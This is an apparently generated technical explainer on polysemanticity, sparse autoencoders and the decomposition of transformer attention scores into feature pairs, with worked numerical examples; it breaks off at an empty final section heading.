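# Polysemanticity and the limits of feature-level circuit analysis in language models

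## What are attention heads, sparse features and polysemanticity?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the networks behind large language models. Many parts of a transformer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things or do several unrelated jobs, so no single label fits them. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity in terms of a much larger set of rarely active units, called sparse features. They then trace circuits, the small groups of features and connections that produce a given behaviour.

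Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. To explain why it links two particular words, researchers split the number that controls the link into contributions from pairs of features and list the largest in a table. To judge such a table, readers need some knowledge of how attention works, what the features are, and how each can be polysemantic.

### The residual stream

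A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the model keeps a running sum at every token position. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to each other through it.

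The model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer passes the position's vector through many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function to the sum.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one.

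The residual stream's coordinates also have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So any meaning in the stream belongs to directions, and there is little point in asking what a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 17, means.

### One head, from input to output

An attention layer contains several attention heads. They run side by side, and each adds its own output to the stream. A head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it uses only a thin slice of what the stream holds. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the query position, the token that attends, and $x_j$ for the stream at a key position, a token that it may attend to (an earlier one, or the query token itself). The head then computes:

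1. a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and, for each key position, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$;
2. an attention score for each key position, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$;
3. the attention pattern, by a softmax: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$;
4. a value for each key position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the weighted average $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$;
5. the output $W_O r_i$, which the head adds to the stream at the query position.

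The softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Many real models also normalise the stream before step 1, and many adjust the query and key for the tokens' positions in the text, so that the score depends on position as well as content.

Steps 1 and 2 combine into one expression, $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The score $s_{ij}$ is linear in both $x_i$ and $x_j$, so splitting both vectors into features also splits the score into a sum over feature pairs. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise combine into a single map, the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves once it attends.

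*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this division with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes with "Sally". At the second "Aunt", certain heads attend to "Sally". Their QK circuits select that token over all the others, and their OV circuits move information from it that makes "Sally" the likely next word. The heads select "Sally" partly because other heads in earlier layers have already added to the stream at that token the information that it is an aunt's name.

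In transformers with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit involves only "keep" and the preposition, and its OV circuit involves only "keep" and the next word.

Researchers can also simplify the analysis by recording a model's attention patterns, holding them fixed, and studying everything else. Attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how they influence one another, at first relied on this. The graph for the aunt prompt had a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but didn't show why any head attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues themselves say that leaving out the QK half of attention makes such graphs useless for many prompts.

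### Three concepts in two dimensions

Polysemanticity first drew attention in neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. In language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the case for it with very small networks, and the idea fits on a sheet of paper. Take two neurons, and plot the activity of one horizontally and of the other vertically. Now store three concepts, say French text, dates and program code, as three arrows of length one that form a letter Y, with equal angles of 120°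 between them. When one concept is present, the neurons show these values:

| Concept present | Horizontal neuron | Vertical neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Dates | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Program code | 0 | −1 |

The vertical neuron has the same activation for French text and for dates, which are unrelated. However the Y is rotated, each neuron responds to at least two of the three concepts, because a neuron stays at zero only for an arm perpendicular to its axis, and no two arms are parallel.

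No information has to be lost, though. Projecting the point onto the French arrow measures how much French is present. If only French is present, with strength 1, this gives 1, and projecting onto the other two arrows gives −½ each. A ReLU, a standard function in neural networks that sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and practice, uses the same arrangement to show where recovery fails. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the point is the same as when no concept is present. If two are present with equal strength, each is measured at half its true strength.

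So the scheme is useful when concepts are rare. If each is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, any given pair appears together on only one token in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows forming a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have far more room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

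Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts as perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists such rotation and chance in training among the other causes of polysemantic neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

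### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer stores concepts as overlapping directions, the natural move is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i a_i d_i + e.$$

Here $b$ is a constant bias vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is that feature's activation on the current token, which is zero for nearly all features. The last term, $e$, is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary does not reproduce. The dictionary has many more directions than $x$ has dimensions. In the simplest design, an encoder computes each $a_i$ as a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero.

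An SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately from few active features. The original method minimises $\|e\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$, the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation. A large $\lambda$ gives few active features per token but a large error. A small $\lambda$ gives an accurate reconstruction that uses too many features for a person to interpret. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that stay active, so the SAE underestimates their strength. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. This sets the sparsity directly, but someone still has to choose the number, and that choice affects how much of $x$ is left in $e$. The language model still computes with all of $x$, including the part left in $e$.

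A transcoder is also sparse, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes a single vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, separating the part of each connection that depends on the prompt from the part fixed by the weights.

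### Features, concepts and three kinds of polysemanticity

The word "feature" is ambiguous because the literature uses it for two things. In the toy-model work, it means a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of this sense. They considered any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they called it slightly circular. In work on SAEs, "feature" often means one of the learned units. It is clearer to call something in the text or the world, such as French or the name of an aunt, a concept, and to keep "feature" for the learned unit, which has a direction and an activation. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction by calling the learned units "latents".

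A feature may match one concept, but nothing in the equation guarantees it, because training rewards accuracy and sparsity and has no term for meaning. People label a feature afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is active. The size of the dictionary doesn't show how many features the model has, because researchers choose it in advance. One SAE for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million were in use. The release notes of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, point out that 30 million learned units would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

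Polysemanticity can therefore occur in more than one place, and removing it from one does not remove it from the others. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to unrelated concepts, like the vertical neuron above. SAEs are designed to avoid this, but a learned feature can also be polysemantic, for instance when a dictionary merges two concepts that tend to occur together.

An attention head links pairs of positions and moves information between them. It has no single activation level, so calling a head polysemantic means that it does unrelated jobs on different texts. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. That is a qualitative judgement about one small and now old model, but the expectation that heads have several roles has persisted. Kamath and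 colleagues name heads after the part they play on one prompt and say that they do not generally expect the same heads to play only that part elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining a head over a large body of text before naming it. Even that may not isolate a behaviour that has no dedicated head. In attention superposition, a set of heads carries more attention behaviours than it has members, and no head shows one behaviour alone. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe attention superposition as a research priority at Anthropic in *Progress on Attention*.

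### When a description captures the computation

A convincing list of well-labelled features can still be wrong about what the model does, so researchers usually check it by intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. Steering scales a feature up or down, or adds its direction where it was absent. In either case, the researcher runs the rest of the model and sees what changes.

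Ablation can show that a neuron matters little to a model's predictions even when its label is accurate. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error (the loss) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Their survey grades claims about features by the evidence they need. The least demanding claim is that a decoder can read a concept's value from the activations, which can be true even if the model never uses that value. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction and finding the model's behaviour unchanged supports a stronger claim. An ablation or steering experiment that changes behaviour through the predicted pathway supports a still stronger one. The most demanding claim is mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the description produces the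 right output by the same steps as the model. It therefore predicts both the model's internal activity and its output in cases that weren't used to build the description.

A description of attention in terms of features has to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs and under intervention, and it has to do so by the model's own steps. A table of products and a procedure for long multiplication agree on every entry in the table, but only the procedure can give a product outside it or show the effect of changing an intermediate digit. Sparse replacements for a model's layers can likewise match its behaviour without following its steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where transcoders that span several layers turn a circuit of many steps into a sum of one-step circuits with matching behaviour.

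## How is attention divided into pairs of features?

The attention score $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ is bilinear, meaning linear in each of its two vectors. So if we write both vectors as sums, we can expand the score just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ expands to $ac+ad+bc+bd$, with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part.

### Multiplying out the score

An SAE supplies the parts. With $p$ for the features at the query position and $q$ for those at the key position,

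$$x_i = b + \sum_p a_{ip}\, d_p + e_i, \qquad x_j = b + \sum_q a_{jq}\, d_q + e_j .$$

Each side has three kinds of part (bias, features and error), so the product has nine groups of terms. Five of them involve an error, and we can collect those in one remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_{ip}\,a_{jq}\,w_{pq} + \sum_q a_{jq}\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_q + \sum_p a_{ip}\, d_p^\top W_{QK}\, b + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + \varepsilon_{ij} .$$

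Here $w_{pq} = d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q$ is the weight coefficient of a feature pair. Each head has its own coefficients, and they don't depend on the prompt.

The first sum holds the feature pairs. The second doesn't depend on the query token, because $b$ is the same everywhere, so it describes the head's constant tendency to attend to keys with certain features. Kamath and colleagues found heads in which the query-side bias interacts with features for names in general, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query token is. The third and fourth terms don't involve the key token's features. In this plain formula, they raise or lower all of a query position's scores by the same amount, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

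The expansion is exact if it includes the remainder. Kamath and colleagues keep the bias and error terms and rank them by size alongside the feature pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expansion but leaves out the error, so its sum only approximates the real score, with an accuracy that depends on how closely the SAE reconstructs the real vectors.

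Normalisation adds a complication. Many models rescale the residual vector before the head reads it, often by dividing it by its root-mean-square size and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned coefficient. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and so on the prompt. This causes no problem for a given prompt, because the divisor is known and applies equally to every feature at that position, but without a prompt the divisor is unknown. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, normalise each feature's direction separately, as though it were the entire vector. They acknowledge that readers may question this and check how much the ranking of scores depends on it.

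### The same pair in two tables

The first sum can produce two tables. One ranks pairs by the weight coefficient $w_{pq}$ alone, which can be done without running the model on any text. The other, a QK attribution, ranks them by the full product $a_{ip}\,a_{jq}\,w_{pq}$ for one query position and one key position in one prompt.

Suppose features A and B have activations 3 and 1 at the query position, and features C and D have activations 2 and 4 at the key position.

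| Query feature | Key feature | Weight coefficient | Activations | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.5 | 3 × 2 | 3.0 |
| A | D | −0.1 | 3 × 4 | −1.2 |
| B | C | 0.2 | 1 × 2 | 0.4 |
| B | D | 0.3 | 1 × 4 | 1.2 |

The four contributions sum to 3.4. If the bias and error terms add 0.6, the score is 4.0.

The pair A–D ranks last by weight size but ties for second-largest contribution on this prompt, because both of its features are strongly active. The order can also change between prompts. If A's activation falls from 3 to 1 and everything else stays the same, A–C contributes only 1.0, and B–D becomes the largest pair at 1.2. The 0.6 may also mislead, since it is a total and could combine, say, a bias term of 2.0 and an error term of −1.4.

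A table of weights is good for surveying a whole model because it covers every pair of features that the dictionary can form, including pairs that never occur together in real text. Liu and Deng compute the coefficients between each SAE's features and the heads of the following layer in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They then apply a softmax across all the key features, as if each feature were a token, and look for query features that put over 95% of this simulated attention on ten keys. They find such features at every depth, though each one is specialised in only a few heads. In Gemma 2, the number of specialised features rises and falls with a period of two layers, which matches the model's alternation between layers that attend locally and layers that attend to the full text. This pattern is absent in Llama, whose layers don't alternate in this way. The weights alone therefore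 contain information about how a model uses attention, at least in aggregate.

Some data helps when explaining a particular behaviour. Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and asked which pairs of input features predict that an output feature will be active. They ranked 10,000 candidate pairs for each output feature in two ways. The first ranking used only the weights, multiplying the attention coefficient by a measure of how strongly the key feature promotes the output feature. The second used a small sample of text to estimate how much the output feature would respond to a change in each pair's coefficient. The second ranking correctly predicted more of the cases in which the output feature was active, and needed fewer pairs to do so, but it also produced more false positives. Around 100 pairs were enough to describe a majority of the features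 well, though results were worse in later layers.

### A table for Gemma 2 2B

*Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of tables computed from the weights alone, without running the model. The tables cover layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, about halfway through the model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream after layer 12 has about 16,000 features. The author multiplied each feature's direction by the coefficients of the normalisation layer and then by each head's query and key matrices, and took the dot product of every query with every key. This gives each head a table of over 250 million entries. The feature labels are descriptions written by GPT-4o, taken from the website Neuronpedia.

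These are some of the largest entries for two heads, with the labels shortened:

| Head | Query feature | Key feature | Weight coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number patterns in lists | Hall of Fame ceremonies | −0.1015 |
| 0 | number patterns in lists | surfaces and their properties | 0.0976 |
| 0 | military threats | military threats | 0.0812 |
| 7 | conditional phrases or questions | conditional phrases or questions | 0.328 |
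| 7 | conditional phrases or questions | technical performance metrics | −0.327 |
| 7 | LaTeX formatting commands | LaTeX formatting commands | 0.2856 |

Head 0's table is hard to interpret, and it is unclear why a list of numbers should attend to surfaces and avoid the Hall of Fame. The query feature for number patterns accounts for 14 of the 31 largest entries, paired with keys as different as interviews, punctuation and legal cases. A feature can appear this often because its query vector is long, which enlarges all its products. The author noticed that certain features recur across heads and suspected that the normalisation coefficients were enlarging them. Head 7's table is clearer. Its entries are about three times as large, and many link a feature to itself.

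The author made similar tables for the OV circuit, multiplying each feature's value vector by the direction that a feature of the layer-13 SAE reads. Some entries make sense. In head 0, a feature for scientific research promotes one for past participles and auxiliary verbs (0.2913), which fits the way scientists report completed work. A feature for mathematical constants suppresses one for social equity (−0.3525), which the author suggests helps the model choose the right meaning of "equal". But head 0's strongest OV entry links the word "little" to mathematical equations (0.633), which the author could not explain. In head 7, a feature for object properties in program code promotes one for healthcare job postings (0.715) and suppresses one for boys and masculinity (−0.7026). The author called this group nonsensical, but still found OV circuits easier to interpret than QK circuits overall.

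The calculation of the QK tables left out rotary positional encoding, which makes a head's score depend on the distance between tokens. The calculation of the OV tables left out the MLP layer between the attention output and the layer-13 SAE. There was an SAE for the attention output itself, but the author didn't use it because its labels were not yet available to download.

The author acknowledged that many labels were poor. For example, features labelled as product descriptions kept turning up on unrelated text. With only 16,000 features for a stream of about 2,000 dimensions, the features were "not very monosemantic", and the author hoped to try an SAE with 256,000. Many heads also seemed to be in attention superposition. The author could not tell how many of the difficulties came from the SAE and its labels and how many from the method. This kind of table can't separate those causes,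 because a mislabelled feature and a head with two unrelated functions both look like an odd pair.

### Four rows that may be one fact

Four of head 7's largest entries involve the same two features, one for legal terms and one for structured data:

| | Key: legal terms | Key: structured data |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: legal terms** | 0.3235 | −0.316 |
| **Query: structured data** | −0.3337 | 0.3228 |

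The list shows these as four separate connections. The author noticed that such groups of four recur and called them "mutual-exclusion tetrads", but did not analyze them further. The following argument is not in the post, but it uses only the post's published numbers.

Suppose the head compares the two tokens along a single axis, multiplying the query's coordinate by the key's, with legal terms at +0.57 and structured data at −0.57. Two legal tokens then give 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.325, and so do two data tokens, because the minus signs cancel. A mixed pair gives −0.325. All four published entries are within 0.01 of these values. Using slightly different coordinates for the query and the key reduces the error to less than 0.001.

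If a single axis produces all four entries, the product of the two positive entries must equal the product of the two negative ones. The products are 0.1044 and 0.1054, which agree to about 1%. If the four connections were independent, nothing would make the products agree this closely.

The pattern extends well beyond these two features. Of the 31 largest entries for head 7, 28 fall into seven such groups of four, and each group passes the same check to about 1%. Each group needs its own axis, because if any two shared one, features from different groups would produce at least one more product large enough to make the list, and there is none. So the 28 rows seem to amount to seven facts, each of the form "attend to tokens at your own end of this axis", and counting rows would overstate the evidence by a factor of four.

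It is less clear what the axis represents. A query feature for political figures has an entry of 0.2036 with the legal key and −0.2181 with the data key, which would put it on the legal side at about 0.37. That seems reasonable, but a query feature for JavaScript event handling also has a positive entry with the legal key (0.148), though its label suggests the data side. Either the labels are wrong, or the axis doesn't run from law to data, or the JavaScript feature interacts with the legal key through some other direction.

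Alternatively, the axis may come from the dictionary and have little to do with the head. In the toy networks of the previous section, one solution stored concepts as pairs of opposite directions. If the SAE's directions for legal terms and structured data were nearly opposite in the residual stream, any head that gave one of them a large entry with itself would produce the same group of four. Measuring the angle between the two directions would settle this, but the post doesn't report it. Head 7's OV table gives some reason to measure it. The entries that the author called nonsensical also form a group of four, and their products agree to within 1%, so they may be one contrast that the labels describe badly.

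### From a board game to Claude

The idea of splitting attention scores into feature pairs dates from 2024. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. For a head that attends to the opponent's moves, they expanded the score from the 14th token to the 13th. The pairs that contributed most joined a query-side component indicating a black move to a key-side component indicating a white one. Some of these components were learned features and others were the model's encodings of position. The head therefore appears to identify the opponent's moves by the player's colour. They note that they explained individual scores but not the relative strength of different scores, which determines the attention pattern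 after the softmax.

After approximating the MLP layers in the Othello model, the same group moved to a language model. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small with transcoders, so that each active feature has a linear effect on the next once the attention pattern is fixed. Their procedure starts from an output and follows these effects backwards to find the attention that contributed to it. It then splits the scores behind that attention into contributions from pairs of features and traces those features back in the same way.

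One of their examples is the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", an induction head (a head that helps the model repeat an earlier sequence) attends to the first "M", and the model predicts "M". The leading pairs match a feature for "Web" on the query side with a feature for "the previous token was Web" on the key side. A head in an earlier layer put the second feature at the first "M".

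Feature pairs can also distinguish cases that look the same at the level of heads. Ge and colleagues compared the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version that begins "When John and Mary". The answer to both is "Mary", and the same heads are involved. The heads identify "Mary" through a feature for a name that follows "and" when it comes second, and through a feature for the likely main topic of the text when it comes first. This is a good argument for looking inside heads, although it rests on two prompts and Ge and colleagues describe their own interpretation as non-rigorous.

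A third project from 2024 addressed the size of the tables. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* notes that nearly every pair of features has a non-zero coefficient, even when the pair makes no difference to where a head attends, so reading off the largest entries is unreliable. The researchers trained dictionaries for the queries and keys in three layers of GPT-2 Small to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the full vectors. They then trained a mask to delete any pair not needed to reproduce the pattern. Of about 69 million possible entries in a layer, only 25,000 to 51,000 remained, which is still far more than anyone could read.

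### Finding the heads that matter

Kamath and colleagues applied QK attributions to Claude 3.5 Haiku and connected them to attribution graphs. Their main addition was a systematic way to choose which heads to examine. A model has many heads and each prompt has many pairs of positions, so computing a QK attribution for every combination would produce an enormous number of tables, with no guide to which ones matter. In the earlier papers, researchers had to choose which attention to study by other means, such as previous work on the same task.

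When an edge in an attribution graph joins features at two different tokens, attention must carry the influence. A head loading is one head's share of it. Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(d_t^\top W_O^h\, W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ij} .$$

The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature's direction into the target's, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$. Suppose $a_s = 2$ and $a_t = 1$. A head with an OV coefficient of 0.5 and attention of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8, while a head with an OV coefficient of 2 and attention of 0.1 has a loading of 0.4. So a head that barely attends to a token can still carry a good part of the influence, which an attention pattern alone would not reveal. The loadings show which heads carried the information.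 The researcher picks the heads with the largest loadings and examines their QK attributions for that pair of positions, which help to explain why those heads attended to that token.

The formula only works if the source and target are in adjacent layers, so the method needs features at every layer. In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can join features many layers apart, and at each layer along the way the influence can go through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 8 heads per layer and 10 layers, this gives 9 choices per layer and about 3.5 billion routes, even before counting the different tokens a route could visit. The number of routes grows exponentially with the distance, and a route through several heads can't be attributed to any one of them. With features at every layer, each edge spans one layer and each route along it passes through at most one head, so there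 are only 8 loadings to compute.

The checkpoints can go in more than one place. He and colleagues had argued for training dictionaries on the output of each module, because the residual stream is the sum of those outputs. They were wary of training a separate dictionary on the residual stream at each depth, since each layer's input and output would then be expressed in different features, and one could not be subtracted from the other. Kamath and colleagues experimented with SAEs on attention outputs and with multi-token transcoders, which replace a whole attention layer. Each feature of a multi-token transcoder has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, according to an earlier update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports. With both methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs.

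They therefore chose SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which He and colleagues had advised against. To handle the change of dictionary between layers, they use gradients to estimate how features in one layer affect those in the next. Using SAEs leaves less unexplained error but loses the linear path through the MLP layers that transcoders provided. Without that path, an edge through an MLP layer describes the model's behaviour close to one prompt and may not hold for another.

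## Does a large table entry mean that the head attends there?

A large weight coefficient does not by itself mean that the head attends to tokens with the key feature. The coefficient $w_{pq}$ has an effect only when feature $p$ is active at the query position and feature $q$ is active at the key position. The model also rescales both residual vectors and, in many architectures, rotates the query and key by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The attention score is the sum of the resulting contribution and all the others, and the softmax converts this score into an attention weight that also depends on the scores of every other key position.

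A table of weights leaves out all of these steps. A QK attribution includes the activations and can include the rescaling and the rotation, but it covers one key position at a time, so it still leaves out the competition between keys.

### Pairs that never occur together

A table usually has far more entries than the head has parameters. A head with 128 dimensions that reads a stream of 4,096 dimensions has about a million parameters in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together, while a dictionary of 16,000 features forms 256 million pairs. Training therefore can't set each entry separately, so some entries are by-products of others.

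The three arrows at 120° from the toy example of superposition show how this happens. Suppose a head should link French text to French text, dates to dates and code to code, and should ignore mixed pairs. If $W_{QK}$ is the identity matrix, each entry is the dot product of two arrows:

| | Key: French | Key: dates | Key: code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query: French** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Query: dates** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
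| **Query: code** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six entries of −0.5 serve no purpose. They exist because three arrows in a plane can't all be perpendicular. If French text and dates rarely occur in the same document, the unwanted entry between them does little harm, so training creates little pressure to shrink it.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and offer two definitions. In the first, interference is the gap between the observed weight and the ideal weight, which a model with room for every feature would have. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

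Olah and colleagues' first toy network passes 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy network, built to resemble real models more closely, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff on size could separate them. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in its claims. They also say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time.

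A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) reported a real example in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. The example involves only tokens, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

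In the same model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss from 3.38 by only about 0.01, while removing weights by size raised it much more. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, though, the largest weights were also among the most helpful. The QK weights were similarly mixed, but they generally had smaller effects than the weights that feed directly into the predictions.

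In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights between transcoder features go unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect are never active together. Neither of these works gives a comparable count for feature pairs in the QK circuits of a large model. The share of unused pairs may well be lower there, because two features can interact through attention if they are active anywhere in the same text in the right order, whereas a connection within one position needs both to be active at the same token.

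### Rescaling by the whole vector

Normalisation makes each contribution depend on features that are not in the pair. If the model divides the residual vectors at the query and key positions by their sizes $n_i$ and $n_j$, a pair contributes

$$\frac{a_{ip}\,a_{jq}\,w_{pq}}{n_i\, n_j}.$$

Suppose a key feature is equally active at two tokens, but other features make the second token's vector twice as long. The pair then contributes half as much at the second token, even if those other features have no direct effect on the head's scores. The query's divisor is the same for every key, so it scales all the scores together. For example, scores of 4 and 1 give the first key 95% of the attention. If the query vector were twice as long, the scores would be 2 and 0.5, and the first key would get 82%.

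To check their shortcut of normalising each feature separately, Liu and Deng compared their scores with unnormalised ones. Across 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation, averaged within each layer, was 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and 0.88 to 0.98 for keys. So the choice between these two approximations hardly affects the ranking of features. But neither uses the divisor that the model applies to real text, so the comparison doesn't measure how far either approximation is from the model's actual normalisation.

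### The effect of distance

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position embeddings as the most common way of telling attention heads where tokens are. The method groups the dimensions of the query and the key into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. In every plane, it rotates the vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because the query and the key both rotate, their dot product depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes the score as a sum over planes, which in the present notation is

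$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \left[\alpha_m \cos(\theta_m \Delta) + \beta_m \sin(\theta_m \Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = i-j .$$

The coefficients $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are bilinear in the query and key, so they can still be split into feature pairs. The angle $\theta_m$ is the rotation per token, which is one radian (about 57°) in the fastest plane and progressively smaller in the others. With common settings (a base of 10,000 and 128 dimensions), the slowest plane takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn.

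At distance 0, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1, so the score is the sum of the $\alpha_m$. The Gemma 2 tables leave out the rotation, which gives the same number, so each entry describes a token attending to itself. The same pair can score quite differently at other distances. The following table shows three hypothetical pairs, using a fast plane that turns 1 radian per token and a slow plane that turns 0.01 radians per token. The query and key vectors are aligned or exactly opposed in each plane, so the sine terms vanish.

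| Pair | Distance 0 (the table entry) | Distance 1 | Distance 3 | Distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plane only | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.86 |
| Slow plane only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Slow plane minus fast plane | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.99 | −0.32 |

The first two pairs have the same entry, but when the tokens in each pair are three positions apart, one pair raises the score and the other lowers it by almost as much. The third pair's entry is too small to appear in a list of the largest entries, yet it has the strongest effect at that distance.

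How much it matters that the table leaves out rotation depends on the head. *Full Attention Strikes Back* argues that heads which retrieve related tokens from far back in the text rely mainly on the slow planes, because the signal there survives over long distances. A table entry computed without rotation should therefore predict attention better for those heads than for heads that attend to, say, the previous token.

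In a QK attribution, the distance between the tokens is known, so the rotation can be applied before the score is split. Kamath and colleagues expect their method to extend to rotary embeddings in this way, but they left the role of position to future work. They note that position probably matters in the aunt prompt. If the text contained several names with titles, the token "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and features for "first name" and "title" alone don't explain why it would attend to that one. Tables of weights can account for position by having a separate entry for each distance, and some work on parameter decomposition does take position into account when measuring interaction strength.

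### Competition between keys

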